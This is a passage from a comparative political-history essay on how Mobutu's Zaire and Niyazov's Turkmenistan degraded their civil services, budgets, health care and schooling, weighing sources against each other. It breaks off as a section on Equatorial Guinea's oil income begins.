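Most of the new owners had never run a business. Many gave their employees' jobs to friends and relatives and spent the firm's money on imports such as Mercedes cars. Bankruptcies and abandoned plantations were widespread within a year. Mobutu then nationalised more than 100 larger foreign companies, but changed course when Belgium protested. By late 1976 he was offering former owners up to 60% of their firms back.

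The seizures weakened the administration by reducing its revenue. A tax collector can pursue a foreign planter more easily than a minister who has just been given the plantation. Emizet finds that taxes on trade fell sharply in 1974 and never recovered. Reno reports that taxes on agricultural trade fell from 61% of state revenue in 1973 to 28% in 1978, although the 61% probably includes other goods, since it is so high for a copper exporter. The state also paid farmers badly. In 1985 its marketing board offered seven cents for a kilogram of coffee, while smugglers paid 42 cents, so farmers sold to the smugglers or grew only what they ate.

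Reno argues that the seizures made rural people dispensable. A government that depends on taxes from farms and shops has some reason to maintain the roads and clinics that keep farmers and shopkeepers productive. Mobutu now relied instead on loans and on mines, which he could run with foreign partners.

### Copper, debt and a power line

The price of copper more than halved within a year of its peak in April 1974. Emizet dates Zaire's economic trouble earlier, to a fall of about a third in its terms of trade (the price of its exports relative to its imports) between 1970 and 1972. War in neighbouring Angola later closed the railway that carried much of Zaire's copper to the sea.

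The government borrowed to keep spending. Zaire's foreign debt, modest before 1972, reached $4 billion by 1979 and nearly $9 billion by 1989. Much of the money went into projects that brought in little income. The best-known, the Inga-Shaba scheme, cost about $1.5 billion, a fifth of the country's foreign debt at the time. It carried electricity 1,800 kilometres from a dam near the Atlantic to the copper mines of Shaba, as Katanga was then called. A new dam in Shaba could have met the mines' immediate needs for about $65 million.

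The builders designed the power line to Shaba so that villages along the route could hardly tap it. Emizet adds that Mobutu wanted Shaba, which had already tried to secede, to depend on power he could control. American firms also received contracts while Washington was supporting his regime. The scheme made sense for a ruler worried about secession and keeping foreign backing, but the country had to repay the loans. By 1980 village blacksmiths were pulling down the pylons to make hoes and beds.

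### Blumenthal at the central bank

By 1978 Zaire's creditors no longer trusted its officials to handle foreign currency, and the IMF appointed European experts to key posts in the finance ministry and the central bank. Erwin Blumenthal, a German official, led the team at the bank. In less than a year he reduced imports, limited bank credit and made businessmen with ties to the regime repay what they owed. The bank could evidently still do its job if someone protected it from the president's associates.

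Blumenthal could not protect the central bank from Mobutu himself. According to evidence given to the United States Congress, Mobutu and his family withdrew $71 million in 1977, $65 million in 1978 and $95 million in 1979. Blumenthal resigned in frustration. Zaire's legislature, which had gained some control over spending under Western pressure, found in 1979 that the president had illegally taken $150 million in foreign currency from the bank. The following year Mobutu abolished the legislature's power to oversee the government. He transferred most of its role to a new party committee of 120 people, whom he appointed and paid between $5,000 and $9,200 a month, when a doctor earned less than $350.

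In 1982 Blumenthal wrote a 50-page report, which soon leaked. It described secret mineral sales, diamonds for the wives of foreign leaders, and a presidential fortune of $4 billion or $5 billion (*Corruption charges swirl around Zaire's President Mobutu*, Christian Science Monitor). Blumenthal told creditors they had no chance of getting their money back, and blamed corruption among those in power. He found that the president's office made "no distinction between state expenditure and personal expenditure" (quoted in Rupert and Ottaway, 1997, *Mobutu’s fall from riches to rags*).

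He had seen the central bank's dealings himself, so his evidence is stronger on how the money left than on how much Mobutu kept. Two of his informants were former associates of Mobutu who had turned against him. Robert Oakley, a former American ambassador, told Rupert and Ottaway that partial bank records from 1981 showed about $1 billion in liquid assets. Mobutu also gave a great deal away, because his followers expected it.

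The creditors kept lending. Reno reports that the IMF paid out $1.3 billion in the five years from 1983, and that a senior IMF official resigned in protest at American pressure to treat Zaire leniently. Mobutu was an anti-communist ally who let the United States use a Zairian air base to supply rebels in Angola.

### Ministers in rotation

Between 1965 and 1990 Mobutu reshuffled his government 43 times, about once every seven months. About 315 people headed ministries between 1965 and 1993. Mobutu often reappointed ministers he had dismissed, and nobody could predict who would lose or regain a post next.

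The career of Nguza Karl-i-Bond is an extreme example of this. He was foreign minister in the 1970s until Mobutu had him arrested in 1977. A court condemned him to death for treason, but Mobutu commuted the sentence, released him and made him foreign minister again in 1979 and prime minister in 1980. Nguza fled to Belgium in 1981, testified against Mobutu in Washington and became one of Blumenthal's sources. He returned in 1985, and Mobutu sent him back to Washington as ambassador. He was foreign minister again by 1988, and prime minister again from 1991 to 1992.

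The reshuffles fit Migdal's account, since a minister who stays seven months cannot build much of a following. Mobutu's readiness to forgive made them more effective, because a politician who had lost everything could still hope for another ministry and so had a reason not to join the opposition. His next job depended on Mobutu's favour much more than on how well he had done the last one. Emizet concludes that officials used their short time in office to enrich themselves. Mobutu gave them some encouragement in 1976, when he told citizens, "If you want to steal, steal a little in a nice way."

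Mobutu was less willing to experiment with the security services. According to a foreign ministry memorandum that Emizet cites, about half of the 37 generals came from his region, and all four heads of the security agencies belonged to his ethnic group, the Ngbandi, who made up less than 3% of the population.

The army these appointments produced could not fight. In March 1977 fewer than 2,000 exiles invaded Shaba from Angola and defeated a Zairian force of 25,000. Moroccan troops had to save Mobutu, and French and Belgian paratroopers did so when the exiles returned in 1978. He could stay in power with an army too weak to defend the country because foreign governments were willing to send troops.

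### Where the budget went

Reno compiled the following shares of government spending from the annual reports of Zaire's central bank.

| Year | Social services | Presidency | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 17.5% | 28% | 29.3% |
| 1974 | 12.4% | 26% | 32.1% |
| 1976 | 13.2% | 29% | 30.9% |
| 1978 | 11% | 29% | 41% |
| 1980 | 11% | 33% | 42% |
| 1982 | 10% | 35% | 32% |
| 1984 | 9% | 39% | 30% |
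| 1986 | 7% | 39% | 29% |
| 1988 | 4% | 49% | 18% |
| 1990 | 2% | 80% | 11% |
| 1992 | nil | 95% | 4% |

The share of the budget for social services shrank gradually and had fallen by more than half by 1986. The presidency's share rose by only 11 percentage points in the first fourteen years of the series but by 56 in the next six, so most of the recorded diversion came late, when other money was running out.

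The World Bank gave a much lower figure for the presidency, 64.7%, which Reno compares with the 95% for 1992. A former Zairian official told him that creditors had understated Mobutu's share to make reform seem possible and the debts collectable, and creditors did have that motive. But the World Bank figure comes from a 1992 report that probably used data from a year or two earlier, so the 80% for 1990 is a better comparison. That leaves a gap of about 15 points, and the two institutions may have classified spending differently. They do not disagree about social services. Reno cites the same World Bank report as showing that the share for health and education fell from 17.5% in 1972 to 2.1% in 1990.

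Other estimates disagree more widely. Emizet also used Zairian official statistics, but he puts agriculture below 15% of spending, while Reno's table shows 29% to 42% until 1986. Emizet puts the president's share above 35% from 1972 and at 90% for 1991 to 1996. McNulty quotes a narrower measure, an estimate that up to 20% of the operating budget went to the president's office in the 1970s without any financial control. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, especially for 1992, when prices were out of control. But Reno, Emizet and the World Bank all found that the president controlled most of the budget by the early 1990s, while schools and clinics received almost nothing.

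### How unpaid officials made a living

Officials' pay collapsed before the presidency took over the budget. *Increasingly wageless?* (Moshonas, De Herdt and colleagues, 2024) reports that an index of civil servants' real salaries fell from 100 in 1970 to 20.3 in 1980 and 10.9 in 1989. By 1995 a civil servant earned about $5 a month. The share of domestic revenue spent on pay also fell, from 53.4% in 1975 to 16% in 1986, as debt payments took priority.

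Officials could not live on a tenth of a salary, so they looked for money elsewhere. Those who dealt with the public could charge for their services. A clerk could sell a permit, and a soldier could sell passage through a roadblock. Emizet writes that by the mid-1970s every public service was for sale.

Schools and clinics changed in a similar but more organised way. As the government withdrew its funding, first on the advice of the World Bank and the IMF and then because it had no money, parents and patients paid fees instead. Moshonas and colleagues found that these fees also came to fund the administrative offices that oversaw the schools and clinics.

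The fees kept some teachers and nurses at work who would otherwise have left, but they also changed officials' incentives. An inspector who depends on a share of school fees has little reason to close a bad school. Patients will pay for an injection, but no one pays an official to keep accurate records or repair a culvert, so that kind of work was the easiest to drop. The arrangement also gave Mobutu a hold over his officials, since almost all of them were breaking laws that he could choose to enforce.

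The treasury also lost revenue. Customs and the tax office each collected about $10 million a month in 1997, and experts told the Deseret News that good management could raise five to ten times as much. The government could not pay its collectors properly with so little revenue, which gave them a reason to keep pocketing what they collected.

### Collapse in the 1990s

When the Cold War ended, Western governments needed Mobutu less. In April 1990 he announced the end of one-party rule, and in May his guards attacked students at the University of Lubumbashi, killing 297 according to Emizet's research. The United States, France and Belgium suspended aid after further killings that year, and the World Bank broke with Mobutu after he took $400 million from Gécamines and refused an audit.

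In September 1991 unpaid soldiers mutinied in Kinshasa, and looting spread across the country. Foreign technicians left, and the mines' machinery stopped for lack of maintenance. Rupert and Ottaway report that copper earnings fell from $1.4 billion in 1988 to $218 million in 1994. Most of the loss came from lower production. They also mention a collapse in the copper price, but the price was only about a tenth lower in 1994 than in 1988. By 1997 Gécamines was producing 38,000 tonnes a year, compared with a former capacity of 300,000.

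Mobutu paid his troops with banknotes bought from a German printer. Prices rose by 9,800% in 1994. A national conference had chosen an opposition leader, Étienne Tshisekedi, as interim prime minister. When Tshisekedi tried to put technocrats in charge of the central bank, Mobutu dismissed him.

Mobutu could no longer support his officers, so he let them make money from mining and trade. General Kpama Baramoto of the Civil Guard, a security force of about 10,000 men, ran gold and diamond mines. The presidential guard shipped cobalt to Zambia. Reno points out that commanders who competed for mines were unlikely to unite against Mobutu, and that some of them asked him for protection from local rivals. The broken roads and railways also kept his opponents apart.

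How far the roads had decayed is uncertain. Reno cites an estimate that 15% of the network inherited from Belgium was passable 25 years after independence. Emizet's fieldwork found only 640 of 165,000 kilometres, less than 0.5%, in use at the end of 1991. The roads surely got worse in between, but such a large difference suggests that the two figures are based on different standards for a usable road. Emizet also reports that the health service had depended almost entirely on humanitarian aid and religious charities since 1991.

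The payroll did not shrink to match. In May 1997 the Deseret News reported a civil service of 600,000, which included drivers for ministries without cars, typists who never came to work and secretaries who left at midday for their real jobs. The central bank employed 3,000 people, while all the country's private banks together employed 2,000. Successive prime ministers had given posts to thousands of members of their own ethnic groups. The government paid its employees irregularly, but they could still hope for a pension if they stayed and would get nothing if they left.

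The 600,000 figure, like most from this period, is a count of names, and many of the civil servants listed may have left or never existed. The same newspaper gave Zaire an army of 120,000, while Reno cites an estimate that it had shrunk to about 20,000 by the early 1990s as unpaid soldiers left. Even so, Zaire's next rulers inherited the obligation to pay a large administration without the means to make it work.

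### How much of the decay Mobutu intended

Reno sees the neglect of public services as a rational choice for a weak ruler and the disorder of the 1990s as a deliberate strategy. Bureaucracies had served secessionist movements, and clinics and public works cost money that Mobutu could use to reward his supporters. He found it cheaper and safer to rule through deals with strongmen and foreign companies. The constant reshuffles support this interpretation, as does Mobutu's decision to strip the legislature of its oversight after it uncovered his misconduct. But Reno infers the motive from what Mobutu did and gained by it, and some of the same results could have occurred without a plan.

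Falling copper prices are the main alternative explanation for the administration's decline in the 1970s. The terms of trade fell before the seizures of 1973, and real salaries had lost four-fifths of their value by 1980, when the presidency's recorded share of the budget had risen by only five percentage points. Falling export income, inflation and debt therefore explain this early loss of pay better than diversion to the president's office does, although the budget figures exclude what Mobutu took directly from the mines and the central bank. *Zaire*, by Willame, Leclercq and colleagues, likewise attributes the shock of the mid-1970s to a combination of national and international events. But copper prices cannot explain everything that followed, because Zambia depended even more heavily on copper and also fell deeply into debt, yet its government continued to pay its civil servants.

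Belgium's failure to train Congolese administrators made the state fragile, but it does not explain when the administration decayed. The administration worked tolerably well from 1967 to 1973, when it had fewer trained people than it did later. The colonial inheritance probably mattered more because it left Mobutu's officials without a long-established service of their own to defend when he began to override the administration's rules.

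Foreign lenders made it harder for Zaire to pay its officials. Their programmes included wage freezes, and debt service took about a fifth of export earnings each year in the 1980s. Emizet blames the IMF for ignoring the effect on ordinary people, but thinks the economy would have collapsed in the early 1980s without the restraint it imposed. The lending itself may have done more harm, because it allowed Mobutu to survive without a functioning tax system. McNulty goes further and treats Zaire as a state that Western governments helped to create and then sustained. Willame and colleagues object to holding Mobutu fully responsible for the political chaos of the 1990s, when hundreds of opposition parties were also competing for a share of the national wealth.

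The decline of the mining company Gécamines is the strongest evidence that Mobutu did not plan all of the decay. A ruler who wanted weak ministries and a steady income would have looked after the company that funded the rest of the state, but Mobutu took its money and let its equipment fail. By early 1997, with rebels advancing across the country, he was struggling to find the cash for jet fuel. Most likely, he deliberately weakened the bodies that could have restrained or replaced him, and he let schools and clinics decline because their collapse did not threaten him. Probably nobody planned the ruin of the mines. He and his associates each took what they could, and nobody had the authority to stop them.

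### Pay in the Congolese civil service after 1997

Laurent-Désiré Kabila's rebels captured Kinshasa in May 1997 and renamed the country the Democratic Republic of Congo. His finance minister, Mawampanga Mwana Nanga, abolished nearly all bonuses for civil servants. *Sedimentation of salary supplements within the Congolese civil service* therefore does not treat the present pay system as simply a legacy of Mobutu (Balungwe Shamavu, Moshonas and colleagues, 2026).

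The abolition did not last. Kabila had promised to pay salaries regularly, so the payroll staff had to work long hours, but their own salaries were too low to motivate them. The head of one division asked for a bonus for his staff, and Mawampanga agreed. In 2004 a later government promised civil servants monthly salaries of between $208 and $2,080. When it failed to pay, employees in each ministry began to bargain separately for bonuses.

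Base pay is still low. The head of an office earned $70 a month in 1992 and $127 in 2024, not adjusted for inflation, although the state's domestic revenue rose from $79 million in 2000 to $10.1 billion in 2022. Bonuses supplement the pay of those who can get them, and for some civil servants they exceed 95% of total pay. The law limits them to two-thirds of the base salary. Balungwe Shamavu and colleagues examined one department in each of the finance and budget ministries and found that none of the bonuses there met the legal requirements.

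These two departments do well because they process the state's payments. Their directors have access to ministers and can delay other people's payments. One director at the finance ministry stopped processing the payroll department's salaries in a dispute over its bonuses, and his own staff then obtained two of those bonuses.

Some bonuses began as rewards for useful work. A finance ministry team checked the banks' charges for distributing civil servants' salaries and found $2 million of overbilling, 27% of the invoice. The director used this finding to obtain a bonus, which he shared among the whole department and later converted into a fixed monthly payment. The payment no longer depended on how much money the team recovered, and most recipients had not worked on the checks.

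Schools and clinics still pass fees up to the offices above them, as they did under Mobutu. In the ministries, work gets done where a politician or a foreign lender wants the result, so staff reliably process payment files and prepare figures for the IMF. In 2005 the finance ministry set up a division to produce the state's accounts and chose some of its best-qualified people to run it. But ministers' advisers took little interest in the accounts, and the division's employees were often among the lowest paid. Almost twenty years later, the division had still not produced a reliable set of financial statements.

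## Ruling by decree in Niyazov's Turkmenistan

In Zaire, many orders were never carried out because the responsible officials were unpaid or absent. In Turkmenistan, by contrast, Saparmurat Niyazov inherited a Soviet administration that still obeyed him, and much of the damage came from officials carrying out his orders.

Turkmenistan is mostly desert and about the size of Spain. Under Niyazov it had some five million people and very large reserves of natural gas. Its health service had been among the poorest in the Soviet Union, but treatment was free. By the time Niyazov died in December 2006, he had dismissed many thousands of health workers, ordered hospitals outside the capital, Ashgabat, to close, and cut university courses from five years to two.

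### Who could have stopped an order

If a government elsewhere wanted to dismiss 15,000 nurses, its finance ministry would estimate the savings, doctors' associations would predict what would go wrong, and the cabinet might reject or shrink the plan. If the plan went ahead, the nurses could sue and journalists could visit the wards. These people don't need to be especially wise, as long as they can make someone reconsider the plan.

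Niyazov's orders met no such obstacles. He chaired the Council of Ministers. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 2004* (2005), he appointed all the judges and could dismiss them before their terms ended, and parliament had no independent authority. The supreme legislative body was a People's Council of 2,504 members with Niyazov as chairman for life. According to International Crisis Group's *Turkmenistan after Niyazov* (2007), it met once a year to praise him. *The effects of dictatorship on health* (Rechel and McKee, 2007) found that the health sector had no transparent budget, so nobody outside the government could tell what share of public money it received.

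The security ministry, a successor to the Soviet KGB, enforced presidential decrees and controlled personnel changes in the other ministries. An official who objected to an order therefore risked his job and perhaps his freedom. He also had little to gain from being right, because if the president listened, the harm would never happen and nobody could credit the official with preventing it.

Niyazov's administration had no way to stop a bad idea, and officials competed to carry out his wishes, even doing more than he asked in the hope of pleasing him. In 2004 he remarked that gold teeth were unhygienic, and officials began checking students' teeth at the doors and sending home those with gold ones. International Crisis Group lists other casual remarks, on beards, opera and newscasters' make-up, that officials treated as law for the same reason.

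### The dismissal of the health workers

Niyazov had been cutting the health service for years before the best-known dismissals. According to Pannier (2000), Niyazov told his cabinet in September 2000 that the medical sector's 88,000 workers were too many. He wanted 10,000 of them gone by the end of the year, along with 5,000 in education, and argued that fewer employees could do more work and earn more money.

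Sources disagree about when Niyazov dismissed the 15,000. A joint statement by Human Rights Watch and other organisations dates the dismissals to 2003. But RFE/RL (2004), an American-funded broadcaster, relayed a Russian news agency's report of the decree dated 8 January 2004. The government published the decree on 11 February, and it took effect on 1 March. These reports were written at the time, so 2004 is almost certainly right. The confusion may come from an earlier round of cuts. According to *Turkmenbashi Wields The Axe* (Institute for War and Peace Reporting, 2005), some 12,000 medical staff had lost their jobs about a year before the 15,000 did.

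The share of the workforce removed is less certain. Rechel and McKee put it at about a third, while RFE/RL's *Turkmen Report* (2004) gives 15%. Niyazov's own figure of 88,000 suggests a share between the two. If the earlier cuts had left 65,000 to 80,000 people in the service, the decree removed roughly a fifth of them.

The decree's stated aims were to save money and use staff more effectively. It covered nurses, midwives and orderlies, and Rechel and McKee say it also covered doctors. It also required specialised clinics, such as those for heart and skin diseases, to fund themselves from patients' fees, though emergency and maternity care stayed free.

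In IWPR's *Turkmen Nurses Devastated by Decree*, heads of medical centres said they were trying to keep their most experienced people through the layoffs, although one nurse would now have to cover two or three rooms. At one centre, staff had to sign a promise not to dispute their dismissal. If they refused, they would get a reference that would keep them from ever working again. A trade union official admitted that the layoffs were unlawful. The union got a few people reinstated, such as pregnant women, but its own staff feared losing their jobs if they did more.

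The government planned to replace the dismissed staff with army conscripts, who cost it no extra wages. According to IWPR's *Turkmen Troops Double Up as Nurses and Bakers*, conscripts were already working as bakers, lorry drivers, train attendants and traffic police. The better evidence suggests that their medical role was limited. A nurse at a military hospital told IWPR that nobody yet trusted the soldiers to give injections, and London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *International action needed on health in former Soviet Republic* (2005) refers to only a small number of conscripts. Some critics spoke of teenage soldiers giving vaccinations and delivering babies, but the evidence for this is weaker. In October 2004 Niyazov announced that he would send 3,000 conscripts to medical centres, a fifth of the number of staff he had dismissed, so most of the nurses were probably not replaced.

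More clinics had to fund themselves from the start of 2005. A nurse interviewed for IWPR's *Turkmen Patients Pay for Privatisation* saw her pay fall from about $40 a month to $10. The head of an outpatient clinic in Ashgabat had to cover most salaries from fees that the health ministry fixed. As in Zaire, staff came to depend on what patients paid. International Crisis Group reports that specialists began to prescribe expensive procedures because they profited from them.

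The country could probably have afforded its nurses. In the week the decree appeared, Niyazov ordered a $6.3 million water park for Ashgabat and announced a $14 million satellite television channel to improve Turkmenistan's image abroad. He also ordered a new $12 million headquarters for the health ministry, in the shape of a snake, the symbol of medicine, and made the ministry pay for it from its own budget.

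### The hospitals outside Ashgabat

Niyazov's order to close the provincial hospitals began as a remark on state television early in 2005 that they were unnecessary. On 28 February a spokesman told local officials that the president wanted them closed. According to the BBC, Niyazov said, "Why do we need such hospitals? If people are ..."

About 90% of the population lived outside the capital, Ashgabat. A woman from Gaz-Achak, in the east, told IWPR that she would need ten hours to reach a surgeon in the capital, and that the plane she needed flew only twice a week. The government pointed to its air ambulance service, which reportedly had one helicopter for the whole country. About a week before the announcement, German surgeons had flown in to operate on Niyazov's eye.

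The order was verbal, and the Turkmenistan Helsinki Foundation's *Strong criticism over proposed hospital closures in Turkmenistan* noted at the time that nobody knew whether a decree would follow. Later accounts differ on what happened. RFE/RL reported that Niyazov closed every regional hospital in the country. Rechel and McKee found that officials did not fully carry out the order after protests from abroad. International Crisis Group reported in February 2007 that the district hospitals had shut and the larger regional ones remained open, though some had lost specialist services. Rural clinics had at most one trained doctor.

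Médecins Sans Frontières' *Turkmenistan’s opaque health system* (2010) shows that at least one smaller hospital survived the closures. The medical charity worked from 2004 to 2009 in the hospital at Magdanly, a provincial town that is not a regional capital. Its staff surveyed women in the maternity ward in 2005 and described patients they saw at the hospital in late 2006. The closures probably reached most districts but not all, and some rural hospitals had already closed by 2000, according to Pannier.

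Foreign protests may have saved the regional hospitals, which no Turkmen institution could have done, but such protests rarely worked. International Crisis Group's *Repression and Regression in Turkmenistan* (2004) found that quiet diplomacy had no effect and that the regime had changed only a few policies, under threat of sanctions or similar pressure. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *Attacks on the Press 2004* (2005) points out that gas exports helped Niyazov ignore foreign opinion.

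### Hiding disease

A ruler can still correct a mistake if he hears about its results, but health workers in Turkmenistan had strong reasons to hide the results of Niyazov's mistakes from him.

In 2004 two exile groups reported that the health ministry had secretly instructed doctors that, from 1 May, they were not to mention tuberculosis, measles, dysentery, cholera or hepatitis in any document, including death certificates. Rechel and McKee treat this as an unofficial ban but note that it was limited, because the government kept reporting tuberculosis cases to the World Health Organization. That summer, Russian and opposition media reported an outbreak of plague with up to ten deaths. Doctors reportedly had orders to record the cause of death as food poisoning. The government denied there was plague and tightened border controls to keep disease out.

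Nobody outside the government seems to have seen the instructions, and the exiles who reported them were Niyazov's opponents. But Médecins Sans Frontières later saw something very similar at Magdanly, mostly after Niyazov's death, when the same system was still in place. Superiors set quotas for deaths and infections and usually enforced them by word of mouth. In September 2008 the maternity ward recorded two positive syphilis tests. Someone telephoned to warn against confirming any more, and the laboratory officially confirmed none after that. The laboratory's records also listed negative results for 121 swabs it had never received.

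Staff also kept their figures low by turning away patients who might die. Doctors sent home a baby born at 26 weeks who had stopped breathing and needed a ventilator. The baby died at home, so the hospital's statistics did not include the death. In 2007 Turkmenistan adopted the WHO definition of a live birth, which counts any infant that shows signs of life. The old Soviet definition left out very premature babies unless they survived for seven days. The new rule should have raised recorded infant mortality, but the ministry did not raise the number of deaths it would accept. This gave doctors a reason not to resuscitate some newborns, because a baby who was not resuscitated counted as stillborn and did not add to the number of infant deaths.

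Some doctors treated patients correctly and falsified only the records. One boy received typhoid treatment while his file recorded viral diarrhoea. Patients like him were better off, but the ministry still could not have learned from its files that typhoid was present.

This evidence comes from one hospital, and the charity had a quarrel with the government, which had restricted its work. Still, the charity's notes are dated and specific, and its staff witnessed most of what they describe.

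### How far to trust the figures

Official figures from Turkmenistan look better than outside estimates on almost every measure. The growth rates below come from International Crisis Group, and the other figures come from Rechel and McKee.

| Measure | Official figure | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Infant deaths per 1,000 live births | 14.1 | 81 (UNICEF, 2005) |
| Male life expectancy, 2004 | 66.1 | 58.6 (World Bank) |
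| Female life expectancy, 2004 | 72.2 | 67.1 (World Bank) |
| People with HIV | 2 cases ever, by 2004 | up to 1,000 (UNAIDS, 2005) |
| Economic growth, 2005 | 21% | 6% (Economist Intelligence Unit) |

The maternal death rate is the hardest official figure to believe. *Health in Turkmenistan* (Rechel, Sikorskaya and McKee) reports that the official rate fell from 55.2 per 100,000 births in 1989 to 4.3 in 2006, which would make it lower than the rate in the Netherlands.

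The outside estimates are not fully independent either. Rechel and McKee could not establish how the international agencies had calculated life expectancy. Médecins Sans Frontières accuses UNICEF and the WHO of passing on government data without comment, and says this penalised honest reporting. Neighbouring Uzbekistan published more credible tuberculosis figures and was criticised for them.

Official figures are a little more informative when they are unflattering. In an application to the Global Fund, which pays for treatment in poorer countries, the government reported that 20.9% of new infectious tuberculosis cases were multidrug-resistant. A 2002 Médecins Sans Frontières survey had found 3.8%. The government had a reason to report a serious problem because it was asking for money, and the two figures may not cover the same areas, but the application contradicts the government's claim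 to have tuberculosis under control.

The dates of decrees, the length of school courses and the opening of buildings are fairly reliable, because foreign journalists, diplomats and exiles could confirm them. Official figures on disease and death are close to worthless, especially when they show improvement. Even perfect mortality data would not show how many people Niyazov's orders killed, because health was already poor and getting worse. Turkmenistan had some of the worst health indicators in the Soviet Union, and the WHO's estimate of female life expectancy had fallen from 70 in 1990 to 66.9 by 2002, before the largest dismissals.

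### Shorter schooling and the Ruhnama

Niyazov cut compulsory schooling from ten years to nine and university study from five years to two, followed by two years of work. From 2003, applicants also needed two years of work experience before they could enter university. International Crisis Group cites a Turkmen human rights group's estimate that the number of university students in 2006 was one-sixth of the number in 1993. Yet the number of higher education institutes rose from seven to sixteen over roughly the same period. Schools became more crowded after independence, as their number fell from 1,800 to 1,705 while the number of pupils rose from 700,000 to a million, or from about 390 pupils per school to nearly 590.

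The pupils spent much of their time on the *Ruhnama*, a book of Niyazov's thoughts on Turkmen history and morals, published in 2001. In one history exam, 26 of the 57 questions covered state ideology. A biology exam included a question on his wise sayings about plants. Applicants for state jobs and driving licences also had to pass a test on the book. WordDisk's *Healthcare in Turkmenistan*, a weak source, says doctors and pharmacists had to take one too, but most of them worked for the state, so the general rule would have covered them.

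Disloyal people could memorise a book too, so the test was a poor guide to loyalty. It probably did more harm by taking time students needed for other subjects. It also favoured people who would repeat what they were told, when the administration badly needed people who would object.

In May 2004 the government told state employees that it would no longer recognise most degrees earned abroad after 1993, and that from 1 June it would dismiss the people who held them (RFE/RL, 2004). Niyazov made it harder to replace the Soviet-trained generation as it retired, though unlike Macías he did not set out to kill educated people. Rechel and McKee describe medical teachers who could barely speak Turkmen lecturing in it to students who did not understand it well, on subjects for which the language lacked words. By 2007 the gas industry was bringing in technical staff from abroad.

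### Ministers and gas money

Many senior officials lasted only a few months. In January 2004 Niyazov dismissed two deputy prime ministers on television but left them in charge of the construction and agriculture ministries for a three-month trial period, telling one that he did not even know his own duties (RFE/RL (2004)). In 2005 the head of the presidential administration and the minister in charge of oil and gas were sentenced to 25 and 20 years in prison. The prosecutor who had overseen their trials was sentenced to 20 years in 2006. Mobutu usually brought fallen ministers back, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with him, whereas Niyazov's ministers had more reason to avoid saying anything that might attract his attention.

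Rapid turnover cannot explain what happened to the health service, however. Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedov, a dentist, became health minister in 1997 and deputy prime minister for health and education in 2001, a post he held until Niyazov died. He had years to learn his job and build up the service, but he presided over the dismissals and closures instead. International Crisis Group is unsure how much influence he had, because Niyazov gave subordinates little room to act. His survival suggests that long tenure does not help an administration when an official keeps his post by carrying out whatever the president orders.

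Niyazov also controlled oil and gas deals himself and kept the profits outside the budget, in special funds that he and a few ministers controlled. These funds reportedly included $3 billion at Deutsche Bank in Frankfurt. Some observers say the dismissals covered a budget deficit, and others say they had no budgetary justification. Both could be right, because the budget could be short of money while the president's funds had plenty. A finance official who wanted to keep the nurses could not propose paying them from funds he did not control.

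### What kept working

The same government watched its citizens closely. The State Department reports telephone tapping, informers and a single state-controlled internet provider. People had to hand in letters unsealed at the post office so officials could inspect them. Niyazov abolished exit visas in January 2004, but the authorities kept a blacklist of people who could not leave. That year, border guards shot and killed six people who, according to the government, were trying to enter illegally from Iran.

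Some parts of the security forces were weak, though. The government spent about $200 million on the armed forces in 2003, according to Central Asia-Caucasus Analyst (2004), but one former conscript told IWPR that his unit had rifles and no bullets. International Crisis Group suspects that Niyazov may have kept the army weak on purpose, as Mobutu probably did. The 700-kilometre border with Afghanistan was poorly policed, and large quantities of opium and heroin crossed it. Many foreign observers believed that senior officials took a share of the profits, in which case the lax control may have been partly deliberate. The services that guarded the president and watched for opponents stayed strong.

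The Security Council and cabinet worked effectively when Niyazov died. Under the constitution, the speaker of parliament should have become acting president. Within hours, the speaker was under arrest and the two bodies had appointed Berdimuhamedov instead, with the support of the head of the presidential guard.

Niyazov had a personal reason to notice when his security services failed. After an armed attack on him in November 2002, the authorities jailed some 60 people and brought back exit visas until the investigation was over. He had no comparable way to notice a failing clinic, because newspapers could not report it, patients were afraid to complain and he had his own foreign doctors. Decay therefore went furthest in services he did not use and whose failure could not hurt him.

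A few health programmes also kept working, with support from international agencies. Turkmenistan was the first country in Central Asia to add enough iodine to its salt, and it became officially free of polio in 2002. Rechel and McKee report that vaccination rates generally stayed high, though International Crisis Group says they fell because officials diverted money meant for supplies.

### New buildings after 2006

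Berdimuhamedov used decrees of his own to reverse many of Niyazov's orders within months. The *Annual Report 2007* of USCIRF, a US government commission on religious freedom, records that he restored the tenth year of school and five-year university courses and recognised foreign diplomas. It adds that 23,000 teachers reportedly returned to work. He later reopened provincial hospitals and brought the number of medical staff back up.

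The return of the teachers shows that some of the damage came from neglect and could still be repaired with money and an order. Medical skill was harder to restore. RFE/RL reports that the government spent $56 million on an eye hospital in Ashgabat and $47 million on a centre for treating injuries. A doctor who had worked in the system for more than 20 years said that hospitals in the capital with the latest equipment often had nobody trained to use it, while village hospitals lacked sterile supplies. A tuberculosis hospital in the south-east was repainted but still had no running water.

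Médecins Sans Frontières considered the changes essentially cosmetic. Magdanly's doctors had officially adopted international treatment guidelines, but the charity's staff saw them give children transfusions of untested blood. In May 2009, after nine months of talks, the health ministry rejected the charity's plan to treat drug-resistant tuberculosis, saying the government would fill every gap in the health service by the end of the year. The charity left that December. Rechel, Sikorskaya and McKee, who used anonymous observers inside the country in late 2008, were more positive. They found new clinics in rural areas and a government that now admitted it had a drug problem, but no reform of how the health service was run or funded.

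A decade later, the political scientist Sebastien Peyrouse reached much the same conclusion in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. The president still made most decisions, the health ministry remained weak, and doctors faced pressure to keep tuberculosis diagnoses within a set limit. In many hospitals, nurses handled every stage of treatment, including prescribing drugs. An economic crisis that began in 2014 led the government to cut subsidies, and the prices of many medicines rose by about half in 2017.

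Berdimuhamedov's son Serdar became president in 2022. According to the European Observatory on Health Systems and Policies, the country again has rural and district hospitals, the president may grant the health system extra money, and informal payments are widespread. In 2025 the state news agency, TDH, announced the construction of two more hospitals, one due to open fully in February 2029 and another, with 300 beds, in the town of Tejen. The health ministry needed a presidential decree to sign the contract for the Tejen hospital, and the decree named the builder.

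## Living on oil income in Equatorial Guinea

Mobutu and Niyazov both had a working administration for much of their rule, but Teodoro Obiang took over one that his uncle had largely destroyed. Within twenty years, oil companies were paying him enough to build a new one. Political scientists have long argued that a ruler with that kind of income has little reason to build one.

### Why oil money makes officials less necessary

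In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy described Iran as a "rentier state", one that lives largely on payments from abroad. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi narrowed the term to states where the government receives these payments and only a small part of the population works to earn them.

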